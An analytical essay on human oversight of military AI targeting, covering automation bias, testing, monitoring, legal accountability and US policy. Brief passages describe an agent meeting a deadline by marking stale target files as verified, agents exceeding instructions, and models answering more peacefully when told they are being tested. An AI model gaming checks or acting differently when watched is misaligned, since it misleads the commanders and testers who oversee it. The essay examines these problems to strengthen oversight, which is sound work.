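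A reviewer who sees one file at a time also cannot judge the combined effect of the strikes. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how these systems affect people's responses to a recommendation from how they affect the scale and speed at which armed forces can generate and attack lawful targets. A lawyer might correctly approve each of 1,000 strikes on its own merits while nobody asks whether the city can survive all of them. Answering that question requires a separate review of the whole campaign.

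The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, heard similar concerns at a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or its suppliers, which hold the figures on review times and refusals.

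Inspectors general might be able to get those figures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give the inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the Minab strike and the aborted operation against the Chinese ship.

### Whether the proposed remedies work

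War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces cannot keep their current model of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it. The easiest changes involve the reviewer, and there is at least some evidence on each.

**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, but they do not show that AI education was the cause. Once Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither background in AI nor accuracy in the practice rounds predicted who followed wrong advice. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a very short course could backfire if it teaches people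 just enough to feel confident. Practice on a tool's past mistakes seems more promising than general lessons about AI, though none of these studies tested it.

**Displayed uncertainty.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9, which is a good result for a change that is easy to make. The West Point cadets also paid attention to information about reliability, switching nearly twice as often when the instructions said their adviser had been extensively tested.

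In targeting, a confidence score may measure the wrong kind of doubt. An image model can report 98 percent confidence that a picture shows a large building with a wall around it, without any data on who is inside. If three models all use the same old database entry, they will agree, and a traffic light that signals agreement will be green. Explanations may not protect a reviewer from bad advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

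Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt defences that must react at once. Five seconds might stop someone from pressing a button by reflex, but it is far too short to open a second photograph. An officer in Gaza who had 20 seconds thought he added nothing.

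A longer minimum review time would be practical for planned targets. Ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day would keep seven posts busy around the clock, which is a small staff for a campaign of that size. But a launcher may move within ten minutes, so the same minimum would not suit every target. Reviewers also need specific checks to carry out in that time, since the doctors in Pakistan had more than ten minutes per case and still followed bad advice.

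A second analyst helps less when both analysts tend to miss the same errors. If each independently catches 60 percent of errors, 8 of the 50 wrong recommendations get through, compared with 20 after a single review. But their mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose 15 of the 50 errors can't be detected from the file because it is out of date, and both analysts read only the file. The first catches 30 of the other 35. Even if the second catches four of the remaining five, 16 errors still get through, four fewer than with one analyst.

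A second analyst adds more by working from different evidence and by reaching a view before seeing the software's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But deciding first means redoing the work, which would use up much of the time the software saved. It also assumes the analyst's own view is useful. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, doctors and AI together did not clearly beat the AI alone.

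A staff could save time by redoing the analysis from scratch for only some targets. At two hours each, 50 targets out of 1,000 would take 100 hours. At a 5 percent error rate, a random 50 would contain only two or three errors, so the staff would do better to choose buildings in towns, old database entries, and sites where a mistake would kill the most people.

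## Testing, monitoring and stopping the system

A reviewer who rejects a wrong target cannot tell that four other headquarters received the same wrong label that week, or that the previous night's software update caused the error. An armed force has to oversee the whole system to find such faults, from the decision on what it may do until it is switched off.

| Step | What it can catch or stop that a reviewer of single decisions would miss | What can still get through |
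|---|---|---|
| Setting the permitted use | A unit using a desert tank detector to find trucks in a city | A permitted use that resembles nothing in the tests |
| Testing before deployment | A weakness that shows up only across hundreds of cases | Situations the testers did not think of |
| Re-testing after a change | New mistakes in an update that is better on average | Faults that take months of use to appear |
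| Monitoring in use | An error rate that has slowly doubled | Errors that nobody ever confirms |
| Decision records | One old database entry behind several mistakes | Anything the software did not save |
| Incident reports | The same near miss in several units | Mistakes that people missed or were afraid to report |
| Withdrawal | Continued use of a tool with a known fault | The harm done before anyone acts |

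### What a test can show

A system's permitted use has to be defined before testing, because a test result means little without it. A useful definition names the task, the region, the kinds of data, the people who may operate the system and the decisions its output may influence. Testers can then collect cases that resemble that use.

Suppose they show an image classifier 300 new pictures and it labels every one correctly. There is a rule of thumb for a test without failures, at 95 percent confidence:

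highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of tests

The classifier could therefore still be wrong about 1 percent of the time, or ten times a day at 1,000 recommendations a day. To support a claim of at most one mistake in 1,000, testers would need it to label about 3,000 pictures without an error.

The rule also assumes that the test pictures are representative of what the tool will be used on, and an enemy can make them unrepresentative. Suppose the classifier misses every launcher under a certain kind of netting but finds all the others. If one launcher in 200 in the test had that netting, the classifier finds 99.5 percent of them. If an enemy discovers this weakness and covers all its launchers with the netting, the classifier will find none. Armed forces can employ people to play the enemy and look for such weaknesses before deployment. This produces a list of the weaknesses they found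 and how hard each was to find, but it does not produce an error rate for use in war.

A general-purpose language model is harder to test than one built for a single task because officers can ask it for almost anything. Ten kinds of task in ten regions, five languages and four levels of data quality make 2,000 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would produce 600,000 answers. If an expert took five minutes to judge each answer, judging them all would take about 25 working years. Software can grade some answers, such as a fuel calculation, but it cannot reliably grade a forecast of what an enemy will do.

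Testers cannot assume that a model that succeeds at a hard task will succeed at easier ones, as they usually could with a person, so they cannot skip the easier tests, which would save most of the work. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites results from Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

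Testing can show how often a model succeeds at listed tasks under listed conditions, and whether rewording a question changes its answer. It can also rule out a plainly unfit model. It cannot show that a model is safe for everything an officer might ask, which is a good reason to keep the permitted use narrow. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, writes in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* that the greatest risk is the lack of a mission-specific framework for judging models before they reach the field.

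The tests should also look like ordinary work, since the models in Chupilkin's experiment gave more peaceful answers when told they were being tested.

### Re-testing after a change

A test result applies only to the version of a system that was tested. Suppose the old version is wrong about 50 of 1,000 test files and the new version is wrong about 30. The update may have fixed 40 mistakes and introduced 20 new ones. Officers who had learned to distrust the old version on blurred night images may not know where the new one fails, and finding out from one recommendation at a time could take weeks. Running both versions on the same files would reveal all 20 new mistakes at once.

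A new database, a rewritten standing instruction or a lower confidence threshold can change the system's recommendations even if the model stays the same. Replacing Claude on Maven was a much larger change, and the users' preference for the newer models does not show whether those models make fewer mistakes about targets.

A full re-test after every small change would discourage useful fixes. It seems more practical to run a short, fixed set of tests after any change and the full set after a change of model or data source. This works only if suppliers announce their changes. Those announcements matter most when a company directly updates part of the system, as OpenAI does with the safety software around its models.

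Some systems could change without anyone issuing an update. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, distinguishes static systems from ones that keep learning after deployment. Most systems are static. Certification shows that a system met certain requirements under certain conditions at one point in time, so it means less as a weapon keeps learning. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what the weapon learns from.

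An armed force could avoid much of this problem by collecting the battlefield data, retraining the system at a base and testing it before sending it out. This would slow the response, so a new decoy might work for several days longer.

### Monitoring, records and incident reports

Even an unchanged system can make more errors when its surroundings change. Suppose a targeting tool had a 2 percent error rate in tests, and snow then doubles that rate. Staff who thoroughly re-check a random 50 of each day's 1,000 recommendations would expect to find one error a day before the snow and two a day once it arrives. Chance could easily produce that difference on any given day. Over 20 days of snow, they would expect to find 40 errors instead of 20, which would be hard to explain by chance. By then the tool would have made about 400 more wrong recommendations than it would have at the 2 percent rate.

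Other signals arrive sooner but are less direct. If a model normally marks 30 launchers in 1,000 images and one morning marks 90, something has changed on the ground or in the software, and staff can investigate before anyone confirms an error. The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is also worth watching, though a fall could mean either better software or less careful reviewers.

When a mistake does come to light, investigators have to work out where it began. For that they would need a record of

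- the version of the model and its settings,
- the question and any standing instructions,
- the documents and images the system used, with their dates,
- the full answer, including the options it ranked lower, and
- who approved or changed the recommendation, and how long they spent on it.

Asking the model again is a poor substitute for keeping records, because its answer may differ and the databases may have changed in the meantime. With proper records, staff who found one outdated database entry could search for every other target that relied on it. The officer who approved one of those targets would have no reason to know about the rest. A bill in the Senate would set rules for some of this record-keeping.

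Incident reports let one office collect what separate units have noticed. If an office had received reports of the earlier errors that CNN's sources mentioned, it might have warned analysts about chatbot findings before a chatbot finding nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship. CSET's safeguards include a central repository for such reports.

Reports of near misses are the most valuable because nobody outside the unit would otherwise hear of them, but people tend to keep quiet if they expect punishment. American civil aviation deals with this by letting pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot fine them or suspend their licences. A report must also reach someone with a duty to act on it, and the 2019 note about the Minab school did not.

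### Withdrawing a system

Someone needs the authority to stop a system and a reason to use it. An officer who switches off a targeting tool during a campaign will have to explain the targets missed that day, while the harm from leaving it on may never come to light. It helps to agree beforehand on what will trigger a suspension. For instance, a headquarters might decide that after two confirmed errors about buildings in one week, it will suspend all AI nominations of buildings until someone finds the cause. Suspending one use, or going back to the previous version, disrupts operations much less than shutting down the whole platform.

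Withdrawing a model completely can take a long time. The Pentagon's removal of Claude from classified work was still incomplete in September 2026, months after the dispute with Anthropic began. A dangerous fault would make removal more urgent, but a headquarters that discovered one would depend on the model just as much. It would need either a substitute that had already passed the tests or enough analysts who could still do the work by hand.

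Some weapons cannot be recalled. Areej describes an AI drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. It had a computer chip and cameras but apparently no antenna to communicate with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it was fully autonomous. If they were right, no operator could have stopped it after launch, and it could only have been controlled through limits built in beforehand, such as a maximum flight time or a geographic boundary.

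### What GAO found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a rare public account of the Pentagon's own oversight, on 14 October 2026. It examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe, lawful and trustworthy enough for troops to adopt quickly. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

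GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, which included tools to identify targets automatically, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But an NPR story, published as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, lists some less reassuring answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
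- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Testing is meant to find risks before deployment, so the first of these results is less damning than it sounds, and the other four teams may simply have searched less thoroughly. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because an official who does not know whether it will happen has probably not planned the staff or the records for it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain those answers. GAO selected ten of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

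The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent office was restructuring. That office used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. The armed services and agencies do most of the practical work themselves, but if the division's three staff looked at all 378 uses, they would have less than two working days a year for each.

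A Pentagon council where different components discuss problems with Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during the gap. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* cites inconsistent interpretation of the guidance as an example of the problems the council is meant to resolve. Lessons from earlier purchases may also be lost, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found in April that Pentagon policy did not require anyone to collect them.

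GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the division's staffing, and the Pentagon agreed with both. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Defense Secretary Hegseth's speech at SpaceX in January is probably a better guide to the department's priorities. He said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

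Hegseth is right that delay can also kill, as it might have killed aircrews over Iran waiting for a warning about air defences. But leaving seven oversight posts empty seems unlikely to speed anything up. GAO argued that filling them would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations, because troops learn through testing what a system can and cannot do.

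Less information is available about practice outside the United States. The senior officers for responsible AI at Britain's Ministry of Defence described their progress since 2024 in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

### Agents and the commander's intent

An AI agent chooses its own steps, so testers have to check whether it pursues what the commander wants as well as whether its answers are correct. Armies face a similar problem with people. Commanders cannot foresee everything, so they give subordinates an intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended result. A lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed and the radio dead can then abandon the plan and still serve the operation's purpose.

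Suppose a commander wants to find out whether the target databases are out of date, so the headquarters tells an agent to verify 200 old target files by six in the morning. The agent could find a recent photograph of each site. It could also mark a file as verified whenever two databases agree, even if both are out of date. That would meet the deadline and break none of the agent's rules. An officer who opened one file would see two matching entries and nothing odd. To notice the fault, someone would have to compare the agent's method with the commander's reason for wanting the files verified.

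Several reports in 2026 described AI agents exceeding their instructions, although Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the high-profile cases acted of their own volition. That may matter little to a commander, since an agent that misreads an order can do as much damage as one with its own aims.

Nichols thinks commanders should treat agents as subordinates, qualifying each one task by task, giving it an intent and building trust by observing how it performs when cut off from its commander. Since giving software an order does not make it answerable, he wants the human commander to own every authority and risk. As a hobby, Nichols runs dozens of agents in his basement that look for underpriced computer hardware, and he says he learned to express intent to them by getting it wrong first.

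Qualifying agents by task is a sensible response to their uneven abilities. Trusting an agent because it has behaved well under observation is a weaker safeguard. An agent that never departs from its intent in 100 missions could still do so in about three of the next 100, by the rule of thumb used for the classifier. That estimate holds only if the next missions resemble the earlier ones. An agent's failure can also do more harm than a failed hardware purchase, which costs only money.

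INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, rejects the commercial model in which agents direct most of the work. Human commanders are valuable partly because they can slow a decision down. Agents built for speed may react to the enemy's agents, and the enemy's to them, in a cycle that people cannot follow or control. Each agent could pass its own qualification and still contribute to such a cycle, so armed forces would need exercises in which the agents of two opposing sides act against each other.

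*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, asks how to keep agents aligned with human intent when an enemy is trying to deceive them. A test of this should include forged orders, contradictory instructions and a mission that becomes pointless partway through. In most of these cases a good subordinate would stop and ask. An agent that has lost contact cannot ask, so its commander has to decide beforehand whether it should carry on, wait or return.

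### Civilian control of armies as a model

Democracies have long needed powerful militaries that they cannot fully supervise but must keep obedient. Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches social science at West Point, compares this problem with controlling AI. His analysis for War on the Rocks, which Lebanon24 summarises in Arabic, describes a double alignment problem in which the state must keep the military aligned with the constitutional order while the military keeps its AI aligned with human aims. He considers AI the greatest challenge to American civil-military relations since the nuclear bomb.

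Lipsky finds several similarities between armies and AI systems. Both can greatly harm society, and both need some independence to be useful. Outsiders struggle to see how either works, so they rely heavily on performance in training. Both also change faster than their overseers can easily follow.

He draws on two theories of how civilians control soldiers. In 1957, the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed "objective control", under which the military gains professional independence in return for submitting completely to the constitutional order. Peter Feaver later described the relationship as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose behaviour it cannot fully observe, so society has to set rules and incentives that make the military act in society's interest. AI adds a party that is not subject to the constitution in the same way and whose reasoning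 may be unclear even to its users.

Feaver's approach to civilian control of the military seems to transfer to AI better than Huntington's. Huntington's bargain depends on officers who absorb a professional ethic over a career and can lose that career, and nobody has shown that anything equivalent binds a model. The rules and monitoring in Feaver's approach do carry over. Developers can even put the same model through the same simulated crisis 1,000 times, which civilian leaders can't do with a general. Incentives fit less well because, although rewards in training shape what a model does later, a deployed model has no pension or reputation to protect.

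In Lipsky's view, the published constitution that Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour consists largely of values and principles, while the US Constitution sets firm rules and specifies who holds which power. He adds that a model cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, so decisions on force that require human judgement should stay with officers.

Lipsky gives the Pentagon two options. It could write clear operating instructions, based on the constitution, the law and military policy, and build them into the AI systems it uses. More ambitiously, military experts and AI companies could jointly write a behavioural framework for military models and use it in training them. Because the military would help write the limits, this framework might fit the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which calls for models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military uses.

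Instructions are easier to inspect than training and can be corrected within hours, but a model may fail to follow them in a situation their writers did not foresee. Training could shape behaviour more deeply, though a mistake in it would be harder to find and slower to fix. Either way, testers would have to check that the model follows the written rules even when breaking them would help the mission.

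Lipsky also worries that if software takes over most of the analysis, targeting and management of operations, officers may lose the expertise that justifies their independence and the public's trust. They would also find it harder to take the work back if they had to switch the software off.

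## What law and policy require, and who answers for the decision

Lipsky's view that a model cannot bear legal responsibility matches existing law. The law of armed conflict places duties on states and people, and it has no category for a program that gives bad advice. An armed force that uses AI must therefore decide which person has to check what before a strike, and who answers for the strike afterwards.

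### Duties before an attack

The main written rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack enemy fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian buildings. A building is a military objective if its location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A database label describes the circumstances when someone entered it, which may have changed by the time of an attack. If there is doubt about whether a home, school or place of worship has a military use, attackers must presume that it does not. Additional Protocol I gives no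 percentage for how much doubt is enough, so a model's 80 percent confidence score does not settle whether the presumption applies.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people sleep in a building, but data can't determine how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify. If a headquarters sets its software to refer a strike to a lawyer only when the strike is likely to kill more than five civilians, whoever chose that threshold has made part of the proportionality judgement for every later strike.

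The rule of precautions requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

AI can make this duty more demanding. If software can compare a target with a recent photograph in two seconds, a commander will find it hard to argue that the comparison was not feasible. Lack of time is a good excuse when a missile is approaching a ship, but a much weaker one when the target is a fixed building that has been on a list for months. In the second case, a headquarters that decides to strike 1,000 targets in a day creates much of the time pressure itself.

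### A commander who trusted a wrong recommendation

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Their makers cannot fully predict what they will do and their users cannot control it, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The claim is harder to defend for decision-support systems, because a person approves the strike.

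Suppose a colonel approves a strike on a warehouse, honestly believing that the vehicles outside are missile launchers. Software has labelled them as launchers, a radio intercept seems to match, and a lawyer has agreed. But the vehicles are water tankers, and the strike kills 20 people sheltering inside the warehouse.

The colonel has probably not committed a war crime. Deliberately attacking civilians is a crime, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excludes guilt if an honest mistake of fact means the person lacked the required intent. The United States is also not a party to that treaty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available at the time. This rule goes back to 1948, when an American tribunal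 at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him.

The outcome depends on what the colonel knew or could easily have found out. The answers below are rough because they also depend on the court and the evidence.

| What the colonel knew or could have done | Likely result for the colonel | Who else might answer |
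|---|---|---|
| The file was consistent and no further check was possible | No punishment | The state, if the attack broke the law |
| A fresh photograph was two minutes away and the colonel did not open it | Discipline, or a charge of dereliction of duty | The superior who set the pace |
| The tool had mistaken tankers for launchers three times that week, and the colonel knew | Possibly a criminal charge based on recklessness | Whoever kept the tool in use |
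| The colonel knew that families were inside and that the vehicles were tankers | Prosecution for a war crime | Anyone who ordered the strike or knowingly helped |

In international criminal law, command responsibility makes a superior guilty of subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, and the colonel in the first row did not commit one, so a general higher up is not guilty under this doctrine. In everyday military usage, command responsibility means that commanders answer for whatever their units do, so the general could still lose the command without a trial.

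The gap in criminal punishment for mistaken strikes is much older than AI. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, mistaking it for a Yugoslav arms agency, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. The United States paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none. General Votel, who then led Central Command, said the failures were not war crimes because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

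AI can widen this gap by making honest mistakes more common and harder to trace. If thousands of approvals rest on trust in one tool, many officers can act reasonably while the force hits targets it should have spared. An engineer who connected a database and an official who accepted a certain error rate may both have contributed to the error without ever seeing the target. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing in Congress that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike, Oliverio reports. A Pentagon inspector general's review in May found that the office's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

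A person can also be blamed unfairly for an automated system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in that position. An officer who has 20 seconds per file and no other evidence fits that description quite well. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the same hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control."

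A partial remedy is to assign responsibility earlier and by name. One officer could answer for the age of the target database, another for the decision to permit the tool in cities, and a third for the pace of approvals. Investigators could then examine whether each officer met a specific duty, instead of asking only whether the last person in the chain was careless. This would not make anyone guilty of a war crime without criminal intent, and it probably should not.

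### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's best-known rule in this area is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Pentagon last revised it substantially in January 2023. An autonomous weapon must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and pass realistic testing. It must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and stop or request instructions if it cannot.

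Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering give the first approval, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including crew-supervised defences that protect a base or ship from attacks too fast for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

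Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how strict its weapon reviews are. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public cannot tell how many have passed or failed.

The directive largely does not cover decision support because its definitions depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may point out or rank possible targets for the operator. If Maven puts the warehouse at the top of a list and the colonel approves it, the colonel has selected it. A cruise missile then flies to the approved coordinates. Nothing in this sequence requires the senior review, because the missile did not choose the target and Maven, which influenced the choice, is not a weapon.

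The Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets do cover decision support, but they have less force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, said in NPR's story about the review that the tenets rest on a memo rather than a department instruction.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and rewriting the definition to match. This would close the gap but would be difficult to apply, because a platform like Maven includes maps, supply data and chat, and its makers update it constantly. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review every update. A workable version would probably send them only the functions that nominate or rank targets and leave small changes to testers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the current definitions to replacing them, although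 he finds that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Appropriate judgement and meaningful control

Campaigners want a stricter standard called meaningful human control, a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Under this standard, a person must understand what the system is doing and be able to change the use of force. Definitions vary, but most require reliable information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to intervene, and someone who will answer for the result.

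The same strike can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a drone searches a ten-kilometre square for six hours and destroys any launcher it finds. Under the directive, a commander who knows the area, has seen good test results and sets those limits may have exercised appropriate judgement before take-off. Under most versions of meaningful human control, someone would also need to know what is near each launcher and be able to stop the attack.

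The United States objects that control and judgement are different. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, it argued that a person need not control a weapon by hand if people have made sound decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A homing missile that steers itself can carry out the gunner's intention better than a shell that nobody can steer. This is a fair point about the moment of impact, but the American standard sets no minimum. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. If a department defines "appropriate" for itself, it can lower the level without rewriting its policy.

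"Meaningful" is vague as well, and campaigners developed the idea mainly for weapons. If it were applied to a targeting list, the colonel would have to understand why the warehouse was on the list, not just sign it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Castro, 2026) treats meaningful human control as one of several measures, alongside design limits and oversight throughout a system's life. That seems right, because a reviewer cannot control what an earlier step has hidden.

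Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that besides the amount of autonomy a system has, he would ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Those questions apply equally to a drone and to a ranked list, so they are a better starting point for rules on decision support than the amount of autonomy alone.

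In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said, "We have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period," according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Read literally, that would extend the American standard from weapons to the whole chain of command. Michael also said that developing targets relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other work led by people. This is hard to reconcile with Stanley's sworn statement that AI helped forces strike 2,000 targets in four days, unless most of that help came after people had found the targets.

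### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified text and described it in June in a story that The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The newest edition publicly available online dates from 2018.

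A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It predicts a move to human on the loop, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Other passages are more careful and warn against relying on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on earlier attempts at automation states that it "is not a replacement for human thinking". The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It concludes that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but supplies none. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever tools they use.

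A chapter about the future influences what officers study and what the Pentagon buys, but it does not authorise anyone to field such a system today, and doctrine cannot override a directive or the law. The chapter also leaves commanders fully responsible while giving them a smaller part in starting each action. A person monitoring the system must notice a problem before they can stop an action, which is harder than withholding approval, and their silence is treated as consent.

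Admiral Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He said humans would first have to be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered." Nobody has published a test that would justify such confidence in a system that initiates strikes.

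### NSPM-11 and the missing directive

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, replaced the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The updated directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", a goal that leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion over how to meet it.

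The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so an AI system cannot formally be a link in it. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a human on the loop and does not require a human to approve each action. Its passage on accountability makes commanders answer for specific obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. That passage does not mention foreign civilians killed in a mistaken strike, although existing law still protects such civilians.

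The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive, and no text appears to be public. On 16 September, Oliverio's report on the hearing in Congress still described the 2023 version as current policy. Michael's comment in November used the old standard, but a new version might keep that wording. The Pentagon could also have approved an update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a text appears, outsiders can assess only the 2023 version and cannot say whether an update would cover decision support.

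Ruben Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona and a Marine veteran, objected to the timetable a week after Trump signed the memorandum. In a letter to Hegseth, he asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked about targeting recommendations from decision support systems. Gallego argued that an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing an accident. He asked for answers by 26 June, and no reply seems to be public.

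Ninety days may be long enough to rewrite a policy document, and the Pentagon had already revised this one in 2023. The greater worry is that officials would have little time to learn from the war against Iran, since the findings on the Minab school are still secret.

### What Congress might add

Only Congress can set limits that a later Secretary of Defense cannot remove alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would write the directive's standard and review process into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits a provision from Senator Mark Kelly, while the Arms Control Association traces most of the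 text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

The draft explains the standard in more detail than the directive does. The systems it covers would have to

- let human operators supervise them,
- include a way to intervene or shut them down,
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control,
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data,
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and
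- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

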